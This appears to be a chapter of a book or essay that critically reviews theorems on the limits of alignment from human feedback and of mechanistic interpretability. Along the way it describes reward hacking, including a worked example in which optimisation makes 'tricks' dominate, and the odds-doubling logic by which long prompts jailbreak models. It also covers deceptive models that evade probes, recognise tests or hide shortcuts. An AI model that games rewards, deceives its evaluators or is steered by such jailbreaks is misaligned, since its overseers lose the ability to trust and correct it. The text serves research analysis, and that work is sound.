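Training on human feedback would still have problems even if the judges never made mistakes. People would still have to convey everything they care about and would still disagree with one another, and an imperfect reward model could still reward the wrong things. These problems are easier to express mathematically than the limits of human judgment, and researchers have published theorems about all of them, often with titles that sound conclusive.

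### The cost of agreeing on many values

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a conversation among $N$ agents, some people and some AI systems, who have to agree on $M$ objectives. Each objective, such as honesty or privacy, gives every possible state of the world a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and different information about the state. They exchange messages until the scores that any two of them expect on each objective differ by at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$, with a small allowed chance of failure.

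Nayebi proves that for some objectives and beliefs, every possible way of holding this conversation takes at least

$$M N^2 \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits, up to a constant factor. The proof counts cases. A message of $b$ bits can distinguish at most $2^b$ cases. To pin down a number between 0 and 1 to within 1%, one has to distinguish roughly 100 cases, which takes 6.6 bits. In the worst case, every pair of agents pays this price separately for every objective.

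Nayebi assumes agents that are cooperative, perfectly rational and able to compute anything, and argues that whatever is hard for them must be at least as hard for real people and machines. But the objectives are a worst case, in which agreement on one doesn't help with the next.

Even so, the bound is low. For two agents, a thousand objectives and a tolerance of 1%, it is $1{,}000 \times 4 \times 6.6$, or about 26,600 bits, roughly a page of text. Nayebi's claim in the abstract that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable" follows only if the number of objectives is astronomical. The paper's example is a separate objective for every state of the world. If it takes a hundred yes-or-no facts to describe a state, there are $2^{100}$ states, or about $10^{30}$, and no conversation could cover them all.

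People can't have that many independent values. A human brain has at most about $10^{15}$ connections between neurons, so eight billion brains have fewer than $10^{25}$. Unless each connection stores an enormous amount of information, everything that everyone values can be described in far fewer than $10^{30}$ bits. Human values are therefore not the astronomically long, patternless list that the theorem rules out teaching a machine.

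Language models may also have much of the information already. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict something like 30 trillion words and word fragments, or about $10^{15}$ bits. By the formula above, that would be enough for nearly 40 trillion objectives. If a model can work out most human values from human writing, feedback only has to point to them. Nayebi replies that pointing to them means picking one possibility out of a huge number, and that pretraining had to supply the bits to tell those possibilities apart, so the bound applies no matter when the bits arrive.

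The reply is correct, but it leaves the claim with much less practical force. The theorem counts bits but doesn't show that they are expensive, and developers pay for pretraining anyway because it makes models capable. In an earlier version of the work, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi also grants that training on human data may give AI systems nearly the same starting beliefs as people. A pretrained model may still not act on the values it has learned about, but the theorem doesn't address that problem.

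Nayebi's conclusion is milder than the abstract. Nayebi ends the paper by calling alignment "tractable in principle" if people limit the objectives, and in slides from June 2026 advises choosing small sets of objectives. Corrigibility is Nayebi's main candidate for such a set.

### Rare states and "inevitable" reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. According to the same abstract, it is "globally inevitable" when task spaces are large and samples are finite.

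The main proposition behind this concerns agents with limited computing power who learn about each other's beliefs by drawing samples. If two agents' beliefs differ only about one very rare state, by a total of $\nu$, they need about $1/\nu$ samples to detect the difference. Nayebi lets $\nu$ shrink exponentially as the number of states $D$ grows, so the number of samples grows like $e^D$. With a hundred states, it is more than $10^{43}$.

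So nobody can find every rare disagreement by sampling. But because scores lie between 0 and 1, a difference of $\nu$ in beliefs can't change the average score by more than $\nu$. If the two agents have no private information and ask only about the average, they already agree to more than 40 decimal places. The rare state matters if it is catastrophic, which the scale from 0 to 1 can hide, or if something searches for it. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating tests on the states where mistakes would do the most harm.

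A companion result shows that the resources needed by agents with unlimited computing power grow only in proportion to $D$. It applies only if the agents first settle on shared starting beliefs and no single message changes anyone's mind by much.

For two agents with the same starting beliefs, one objective and a tolerance of a half, Nayebi also calculates a step count with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound for one procedure, which also has to make the agents' conversation look like one between ideal reasoners, so it doesn't show that agreement takes that long.

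None of these results includes a system that pursues a reward. They show that limited checking leaves rare states unchecked, so there may be something to exploit, but they don't show whether training would find it.

### When the score and the goal come apart

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse and colleagues, studies how a true reward relates to a proxy, the score that training uses. A proxy is unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the 2022 paper's main theorem: if a system can adjust its behaviour a little in any direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank all behaviours exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score.

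For example, suppose the true reward is 2 points for each accurate answer and 1 for each polite one, while the proxy gives 1 point for either. A model that gives up two accurate answers to gain three polite ones raises the proxy by 1 and lowers the true reward by 1. In the general proof, both rewards are likewise weighted sums of how often things happen, and unless the two sets of weights are proportional, some trade raises one sum and lowers the other.

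The proof works only if every such trade is available. If the system can choose from only finitely many behaviours, then apart from some degenerate cases there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and differs from the true reward. Computers are finite, so strictly speaking this second theorem covers every neural network. But it gives no way to find the proxy without knowing the true reward, so it offers developers little reassurance.

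Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest a version that ignores small losses. They also say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes the stronger claim that hacking is a "structural inevitability" whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than the true objective. The argument comes from economics, where Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to those that are easy to measure. This explains why a distortion should appear, but some distortions are small, and employers routinely use imperfect measures.

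How large the distortion becomes depends on how hard training pushes, which developers limit through $\tau$, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training worked perfectly, the resulting model would be

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$$

In other words, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score $r(x,y)$.

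Suppose a model gives ordinary answers 90% of the time and good ones 10% of the time. About once in a million answers, it produces a trick, which is worthless but fools the reward model. The reward model scores ordinary answers 0, good ones 1 and tricks 3.

| Penalty weight $\tau$ | Ordinary answers | Good answers | Tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 77% | 23% | 0.002% |
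| 0.2 | 5% | 78% | 17% |
| 0.1 | almost none | 0.02% | 99.98% |

Moderate training makes the model much better, but training it harder ruins it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between training on the true reward and training on a proxy grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with $1/\tau$.

They also prove that averaging several reward models reduces the damage if their errors are unbiased. In the example, if three other reward models gave tricks a 0, a trick's average score would be 0.75, and even at $\tau = 0.1$ fewer than one answer in a million would be a trick. If all four models made the same mistake, averaging would change nothing.

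Despite its title, this paper contains no impossibility result. Its main theorem gives the largest possible gain in reward for a given penalty. In experiments on safety and summarisation, generating many answers and keeping the highest-scoring one came close to this limit. The usual training methods fell well short, so there is room for better ones.

### The trilemma and Murphy's Laws

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) claims that no system trained on human feedback can simultaneously be representative of humanity, robust to attacks and changing conditions, and feasible to train, which it calls the Alignment Trilemma. According to the abstract, the paper proves that representing the world's population to within 0.01, with a failure rate below 0.001, takes a number of operations that grows like $2^d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions needed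 to describe the context.

The body of the paper gives an "Informal Trilemma Statement" and discusses each trade-off, but it doesn't include a full proof. The researchers describe it as a position paper and refer to their "complexity sketches". So the trilemma is best treated as a conjecture, and its definitions give some reason to doubt it.

A model counts as representative if the training process estimates its average value to the population correctly, to within $\varepsilon$. Pollsters solve this kind of problem routinely. If people rate a model between 0 and 1, the number of randomly chosen people needed to estimate the average to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance $p$ of missing, is at most

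$$\frac{\ln(2/p)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $p = 0.001$, the required sample is about 38,000 people, and comparing a million candidate models raises it to only about 107,000. It doesn't depend on the size of the population. Sahoo and colleagues say 10 to 100 million samples are needed.

The definition of robustness also allows sampling, because it requires a model to do well under all but a fraction $\delta$ of disturbances. If a model survives 3,000 randomly chosen disturbances, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.001. The work required becomes exponential again if the model must survive the worst of $2^d$ disturbances and nothing learned from one context carries over to another.

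A stricter version of the trilemma could still be true, because an accurate average can hide a minority that hates the model, and attackers don't choose disturbances at random. But someone would have to state and prove that version. Sahoo and colleagues themselves suggest settling for about 30 core values and 100 realistic scenarios, and say that current systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits".

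Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, does give a formal proof. In a fraction $\alpha$ of situations, the "hard" ones, people's feedback is biased. There are two possible worlds, in which opposite answers are right in the hard situations, and a learner may ask for at most $n$ comparisons. Gaikwad proves that in at least one of these worlds the learner must fall short of the best possible result by at least

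$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa}$$

where $\gamma$ is the amount at stake and $\kappa$ measures how much one comparison can reveal. Each comparison reveals only a little, and only when it concerns a hard situation, so after a few comparisons the learner may still bet on the wrong world.

The gap in the theorem shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate, despite the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins". Suppose 5% of situations are hard and labels there split 60 to 40, two of the settings Gaikwad proposes for simulations. The guaranteed shortfall starts at a quarter of $\gamma$ and falls to 0.4% of $\gamma$ after 1,000 comparisons and to less than $10^{-18}\gamma$ after 10,000. A second theorem implies that if the learner knows which situations are hard, about 4,600 comparisons are enough to bring the actual shortfall below 1% of $\gamma$.

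The model also has a problem. Suppose 60% of labels favour A in each of two worlds. A is right in the first world, so 60% of the labels are correct, and B is right in the second, so only 40% are. The learner sees the same labels in both worlds and can't tell them apart however much feedback it gets, even if someone points out the hard situations. The second theorem works only if the labels lean towards A when A is right and towards B when B is right. But then the feedback is merely noisy, and it is unsurprising that more data helps.

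The literal version of the model supports the subtitle better than the theorem does. If feedback may be wrong in an unknown direction, more of the same feedback can't reveal the error, so people need an independent check. Even without one, if scores run from 0 to 1 and 5% of situations are hard, an AI model that is right in all the others loses at most 0.05 on average. This is reassuring unless the hard situations are the dangerous ones or training makes them more common. Gaikwad argues that training does, but the argument depends on a correlation between high scores and hard situations that Gaikwad asserts without proof.

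### Combining preferences that conflict

People with different values may disagree even if they all judge perfectly. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can combine people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking and meet four conditions. The rule must work for every possible set of rankings. If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking must put A above B. The group's ranking of A against B must depend only on how people rank those two. And no one can be a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

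The difficulty can arise with just three people. One ranks three answers, from best to worst, A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward model can reproduce these majorities, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

Arrow's proof uses the same pattern. It considers groups whose shared preferences always prevail. All the voters together are such a group, because the rule must respect unanimity. The proof splits a group of this kind in two and gives rankings like the three above to the two parts and to everybody else. This shows that one of the two parts must also always prevail. Repeating the step shrinks the group until it has one member, who is a dictator.

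*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) says the chance of such a cycle approaches certainty as more people give feedback, but this can't be true in general. If people rank three answers at random, the chance levels off at about 9% as the number of people grows. Cycles become likely when there are many answers to compare, as there are for a language model.

Training on human feedback avoids cycles by violating the condition that the group's ranking of A against B should depend only on how people rank those two. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites the result that the best-fitting rewards rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting method that gives an option one point each time someone ranks another option below it. Suppose 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for first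 place and one for second, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. B wins, although 60 of the 100 people like A best. Without C, A would beat B by 60 to 40.

Whether this is a failure is debatable. Forty people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so a sensible committee might also pick B. But the result depends on which other answers happened to be in the comparison, and few developers choose those answers with voting theory in mind. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that adding similar options can change the winner in the same way.

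Some results apply more directly to reward models. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reports that Qiu proved a version of Arrow's theorem for preferences learned from a finite sample. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that simple reward models can give a higher score to an answer that is worse in every respect. Their result is more worrying than Arrow's because it applies to a case where values don't conflict.

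An AI system rarely needs to do what Arrow showed to be impossible. A chatbot has to give an answer, not a complete ranking of all answers for everyone, and it can give different answers to different people. It can also choose at random. In the three-person cycle, if it picks each answer a third of the time, no single answer beats that lottery on average. Arrow's rules also use only the order of people's preferences, while a system could ask how strong those preferences are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several methods that make the choice of rule explicit, including personalised rewards and MaxMin-RLHF, which tries to serve the worst-off group of users.

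Some decisions do have to be the same for everyone, such as which dangerous requests a public model refuses, or what a very powerful system does with a shared resource. Someone then has to choose a rule that is unfair by some standard, as every parliament does. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats alignment as partly the problem of finding fair principles for combining people's different values. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes impossibility results like Arrow's as "suggestive but not directly dispositive" for alignment, which seems right. These results exclude a rule that nobody could object to, but they don't show that an AI system must do something nearly everyone opposes, which is what people usually fear.

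### Behaviour that is rare but still possible

Training that discourages a behaviour usually leaves it possible. In the formula for the trained model, $e^{r/\tau}$ gets close to zero for an answer with a very low score but never reaches it.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, worked out a consequence of this in the early days of ChatGPT, when users were finding ways to make it break its rules. They describe a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. As the model reads a text, the weight moves towards whichever part predicts that text better:

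$$\text{new odds of bad part} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{text} \mid \text{bad part})}{P(\text{text} \mid \text{good part})}$$

If the odds start at a million to one against the bad part, 20 doublings make them about even, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. Ten more put them at about a thousand to one in favour. Wolf and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, some long enough prompt will bring out any behaviour that a bad part produces, however small its weight.

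The result is useful and subtler than the paper's title suggests. Making the bad part a billion times rarer adds only 30 doublings, so rarity protects users very well against accidents but much less well against someone trying to elicit the bad behavior.

The proof requires the bad part to remain distinguishable from the good part, so that the doublings never run out. A model could avoid the theorem's conclusion if its good part learned to expect hostile text and refuse anyway, since such text would no longer be evidence for the bad part. The theorem also assumes that prompts can be as long as necessary, and it covers only the model itself. Developers can limit prompt length and put separate filters around the model.

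Dutt and colleagues study those filters. They call training "support-preserving" if everything the model could do before remains possible afterwards, at a lower probability. They argue that a filter with limited computing power may not catch every harmful answer that such a model can still produce, partly because the model can reason for longer than the filter. Their abstract is fairly cautious, with "arguments indicating" that filters "may fail". When they tested several models with different kinds of filters, more filtering reduced the share of harmful answers at first, but the share then levelled off above zero.

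The experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the filters relied on simple signals such as keywords and the researchers also used a keyword rule to decide which answers were harmful. The plateau may therefore be specific to those filters, or it may be partly due to the rule counting harmless answers as harmful.

Zero probability is also the wrong target. Ordinary language models give every sequence of words some probability, so no training of the usual kind could reach zero. If a model had produced a billion answers every second since the Big Bang, an answer with a probability of $10^{-30}$ would still almost certainly not have appeared by chance. An attacker would have to double that probability about 100 times to make the answer likely, and whether a good filter would stop the attempt is an empirical question.

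| Result | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nayebi, communication | Cheap agreement on an astronomical number of unrelated objectives | Small sets of objectives, and values with a pattern that pretraining can pick up |
| Nayebi, sampling | Finding every rare disagreement by drawing samples | Tests aimed at dangerous states; whether training exploits the rest |
| Skalse and colleagues | A different, informative proxy that is safe under every possible adjustment | Proxies whose errors are small, or that training never reaches |
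| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | A gain in reward above an exact ceiling | Better training methods below it, and reward models with independent errors |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Nothing yet, since the trilemma is a conjecture | Approximate success, which their definitions seem to allow |
| Gaikwad | Learning from too few noisy comparisons | More comparisons, or an independent check if the feedback is misleading |
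| Arrow | A group ranking that meets all four conditions | Personalised answers, random choice, strength of preference, and rules with known flaws |
| Wolf and colleagues | Safety from rarity alone, if prompts can be long enough and the bad part stays distinguishable | Models that expect hostile text, limits on length, and outside filters |
| Dutt and colleagues | Reaching a probability of exactly zero by reweighting | Probabilities too small to matter, and stronger filters |

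## Is it intractable to understand a neural network from the inside?

Training can reward a model for misleading its judges, and no set of tests covers everything a model might do. Researchers would therefore also like to examine the computation that produces a model's answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, made the hopeful case in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). Today developers can find a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into breaking its rules, only by trying prompts until one works. Amodei wrote that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

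Critics give three reasons to doubt that we can understand neural networks from the inside. Finding the right explanation of a network may take too much computation, there may be no single right explanation, or any accurate explanation may be too complex for a person to grasp. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, the prime factors of a 600-digit number are short and unique but may be impossible to find in practice, while a telephone directory is easy to get but far too long to learn.

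### The smallest circuit, and one that will do

To test whether a set of components is the circuit for a behaviour, researchers hold all the other components at fixed values, such as zero or their averages, and check whether the output stays the same. They call this patching. They usually want a small circuit because it is easier to understand.

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) analyzes how hard it is to answer various questions about circuits in multilayer perceptrons, the type of network that Rumelhart and his colleagues trained in 1986. Finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the network's output is NP-hard, even for a single input. So is finding the smallest set of components whose removal changes the output. Accepting a circuit that is only approximately the smallest doesn't make the problem tractable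 in general.

A network with 100 components has

$$2^{100} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

possible subsets, and checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years. That alone proves nothing, since chess also has far more lines of play than a good program needs to examine. The case for hardness rests on the NP-hardness proof, which doesn't depend on this count.

Some more modest questions are easy. One is which neurons respond strongly to every input in one list and to none in another, which can be answered by running the inputs and checking. Another is how to find a circuit with at least one component it can't work without. If components are added one at a time, the circuit fails when it is empty and works when it includes the whole network, so at some point adding a component makes it work. The circuit at that point needs that component. Repeatedly halving the range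 finds such a point in about seven tests for 100 components.

A more useful circuit is one from which no single component can go. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the obvious method, which is to try removing each component in turn, leave it out if the circuit still works, and go round again until nothing more can go. Every round except the last removes at least one component, so the number of tests is at most

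$$100 + 99 + \dots + 1 = 5{,}050$$

This method can stop too early. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two on-off inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components that compute

$$x_2, \quad x_1, \quad x_1, \quad x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad 0$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or. The output is the exclusive-or of all six. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, and so do the two copies of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which leaves $x_2$. Deletion gets rid of the last component, which does nothing, and then gets stuck, because removing any one of the other five changes the output. Yet the first component would have been enough by itself.

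Deletion gets stuck here because adding a component can break a working circuit. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, a single pass of 100 tests produces one from which no group of components, of any size, can be removed without breaking it. Adolfi and colleagues had left open how hard it is to find such a circuit in general. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition, a circuit that passes a strict enough test will still pass when components are added. To pass, the circuit must match the network throughout a whole region of inputs, and must keep matching it whatever values the other components could take on inputs from a region at least as large.

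They also have a way to calculate a size that no working circuit can go below. They look for small groups of components where no circuit works without at least one member of the group. With 100 components, there are 166,750 groups of up to three to check. Every working circuit must include a member of each group they find, so it can't be smaller than the smallest set that does. Finding that set is an NP-complete problem, but modern solvers often handle it well in practice. In some of the experiments, plain deletion had already reached that size, so it had found the smallest possible circuit without a search of all the subsets.

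The same experiments also revealed a problem with the usual way of testing a circuit, which is to check it on a sample of inputs. On four image datasets, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits that passed this kind of test stayed accurate throughout the region around those inputs. Circuits with a mathematical certificate are guaranteed to stay accurate throughout that region, and they were only slightly larger. On one dataset, though, certification took about 50 minutes per circuit, compared with a quarter of a second for the usual method. The networks were small image classifiers, and the certification software can't yet handle anything like a frontier language model.

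The hardness theorem rules out an efficient method that always finds the smallest circuit, but safety researchers don't need a method that strong. In practice, the problems are that a single test can take a lot of computation if it has to cover every input, and that a circuit with no unnecessary parts may still have a million parts.

### Eighty-five circuits for exclusive-or

In the six-component example, the second and fourth components together also produce $x_2$, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and this circuit needs both of them. The network therefore contains two circuits that produce $x_2$ and share no components, and there is no obvious reason to say that one rather than the other is what the network "really" does.

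In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for this in trained networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. One network, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, had learned exclusive-or. They found 85 circuits in it that each computed exclusive-or perfectly without the rest of the network. When they interpreted each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, they found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, more than 45,000 in all.

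One neuron can have two readings. Suppose a neuron adds its two inputs, so that its value is 0 when both are off, 1 when only one is on, and 2 when both are on. The neuron is an OR gate if values of 1 and above count as "yes", and an AND gate if only 2 does. Nothing in the neuron determines which threshold is correct.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction. They started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network that behaved like its intermediate steps, even when the researchers interfered with those steps. They tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, some for each.

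As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

How much this matters to a safety auditor depends on whether the competing explanations predict different behaviour. With exclusive-or they can't, because there are only four inputs and every explanation gets all four right. A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request in a test, and an auditor finds two explanations that fit its internal activity equally well. In one, the model recognises danger. In the other, it recognises requests that look like safety tests. The explanations predict different behaviour only for a dangerous request that doesn't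 look like a test, which is the case the auditor cares about. An auditor who picked the first explanation because it was simpler or came up first would still not know whether the model would refuse such a request.

The same problem applies to repairs. If several circuits can each produce a harmful behaviour, disabling the one the auditor reported may leave another working.

One good reply, which Méloux and colleagues accept, is that an explanation may not have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, for example, posit different basic quantities but predict the same motions, and physicists use both without trouble. On this view, the auditor should test inputs on which the explanations disagree, or change an internal value and see which explanation predicted the result. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter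 standards, under which an explanation would have to account for all of the network's internal states and justify whatever it leaves out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) tries to avoid choosing between interpretations by comparing the computations themselves. These are made of real numbers, so the distance between two of them can be measured.

The counts may also exaggerate the problem for large models. When Méloux and colleagues trained one small network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one task to four, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. A language model's huge number of tasks may reduce the number of explanations in the same way, but its billions of weights may increase it, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Méloux and colleagues think that anyone who expects the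 problem to disappear at scale should show why. That is reasonable, but an enumeration of toy networks doesn't show that the problem persists either.

### A terabyte of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to the goal of understanding a neural network from the inside. They think a neural network is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, in which a huge number of weak connections produce patterns that no part has on its own. Meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking individual molecules. A driver often can't say why they picked one parking space over the next, because too many small influences went into the choice. They see no reason to expect an AI system's reasoning to be easier to spell out, and they say the idea that it follows steps a person could grasp is just "an assumption".

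Their more specific argument is about size. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, and a paragraph that a person can hold in mind fills less than a kilobyte, so an explanation of that length would be about a billion times shorter than the model. If such an explanation were possible, they say, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for deciding whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago. A summary that keeps the main patterns will also lose the rare cases, where the danger tends to be.

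The last point is the strongest, because it applies to any summary, however clever. The billion-to-one ratio is less convincing, because it matters only if one person has to hold the whole explanation in mind at once. Nobody understands an airliner that way; engineers understand parts of it and look up the rest. An explanation of a network could run to millions of pages and still be useful if people, or programs they trust, could search it. The size of the weights is also only an upper limit on how much there is to explain. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves mention that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as evidence that organisation matters more than individual components, but it also suggests that a good part of those terabytes is redundant.

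Most importantly, the ratio is for an explanation of everything a model does. A narrower question, such as whether the model tries to exploit errors in its reward model, has a yes-or-no answer, and the evidence for that answer may be short too.

The rest of their case is the field's track record. In 2015 researchers began producing images that showed what activates single neurons in image classifiers. Some neurons seemed to respond to things like whiskers, but many turned out to respond to several unrelated things as well. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a decision, barely changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one set of texts and to another kind in a different set. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months finding the components behind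 one skill of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

This is a stronger record of failure than Lighthill had, because capable, well-funded people tried several different methods. But those methods had different aims. Saliency maps are meant to show which inputs matter rather than describe a mechanism, so their failure is weak evidence about circuits. The months spent on Chinchilla show how much time the work took when people did it by hand.

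Hendrycks and Hiscott, too, want researchers to look inside the network. They favour representation engineering, which also lets researchers strengthen or weaken the patterns of activity that correspond to properties such as honesty. They disagree with Amodei about the scale at which to look. He compares the aim of interpretability to an MRI scan, and they answer that an MRI scan shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron.

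### Three features in two neurons

The method that raised the highest hopes, and then disappointed many people, is meant to deal with superposition. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. A feature is anything the network keeps track of, such as whether a text is in French.

For example, two neurons can store three features if each feature pushes their values in a different direction, with the three directions 120 degrees apart:

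$$d_1 = (1, 0), \quad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, the network measures how far the two neurons' values point in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, so a rule that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. If the first two are active, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, and the rule still works. But if all three are active, they cancel out and both neurons are at zero, the same as when no feature is active. This arrangement lets two neurons represent three features as long as few are active at once. However, someone who studies either neuron alone will find that it responds to a mix of unrelated things.

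A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rewrites the first network's activations $h$ as

$$h \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where training pushes most of the strengths $f_i$ to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that make a given $f_i$ large and try to name the feature.

In March 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving this work lower priority. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, the team had tried sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and a simple baseline did better. This result counts for more than most because sparse autoencoders were the team's leading approach and it had good reason to want them to work.

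In the same month, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used related tools to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at particular answers. Asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. They reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only part of what the model was doing. This is far from full understanding, but an approach that could never work would not be expected to give insight into a quarter of the prompts.

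### Nanda's narrower claim

Neel Nanda helped found the field of mechanistic interpretability and leads a team working on it at Google DeepMind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025), he surprised people by giving up his earlier view that looking inside a network is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The argument for that view is that a sufficiently sophisticated deceptive system can say whatever its overseers want to hear, but faking its internal processes seems much harder.

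Nanda replies that this holds interpretability to a lower standard than rival methods. It is obvious that a model's behaviour could mislead, but the tools for looking inside have equally deep flaws, including superposition and the errors that every current method introduces. It is also hard to show that a model is not deceptive, because an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows how much of the model they would have to understand to rule that out.

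By "highly reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Such a high bar makes sense for rare events. Suppose a detector flags 99% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, and one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. Out of a million answers, it will flag 99 of the 100 deceptive ones, miss the other, and wrongly flag 9,999 honest ones, so about 99% of its alarms will be false.

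The detector in this example could be a probe, a weighted sum of a model's activations that is compared with a threshold. A probe is essentially Rosenblatt's output unit, with a language model supplying the detectors that feed it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda called himself a "big convert to probes", which he described as simple, boring and effective. Naseem (2026) points out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* that a probe may pick up information that the model contains but doesn't use. When a reader commenting on Nanda's essay mentioned a probe for strategic deception that was 95 to 99% accurate, Nanda replied that he would be shocked if probes passed 99% on unfamiliar material in new generations of models.

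Another reader suggested a way around the problem of the missing piece. If people understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. This is sound in principle, but a third reader objected that existing explanations account for perhaps 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers have tried to explain.

Nanda calls his claim a forecast about research by people, and says he isn't very confident of it. He also says he can't reason well about what AI researchers might achieve, a scenario he describes as "thousands of years of mech interp geniuses in a data center". This is a serious exception, since teams of AI agents already do some alignment research.

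He also thinks interpretability is worth having. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous cases will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent. If they miss the same cases, the second check adds nothing. A model that has learned to sound honest may wrongly pass every test that relies on its output, so a check on its activations is useful even if it is no more accurate than the others. Such a check might have helped in the Google training run where a misapplied penalty led a model to write less about its shortcuts while it kept taking them.

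Nanda has since changed his team's work to match. Robert Wiblin, introducing the 80,000 Hours interview, wrote that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), Nanda said that his team now prefers tasks on which it can measure success with today's models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested. In that work, steering, which adds a suitable direction to the model's activations, achieved more than complicated methods.

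### A hidden objective and four teams of auditors

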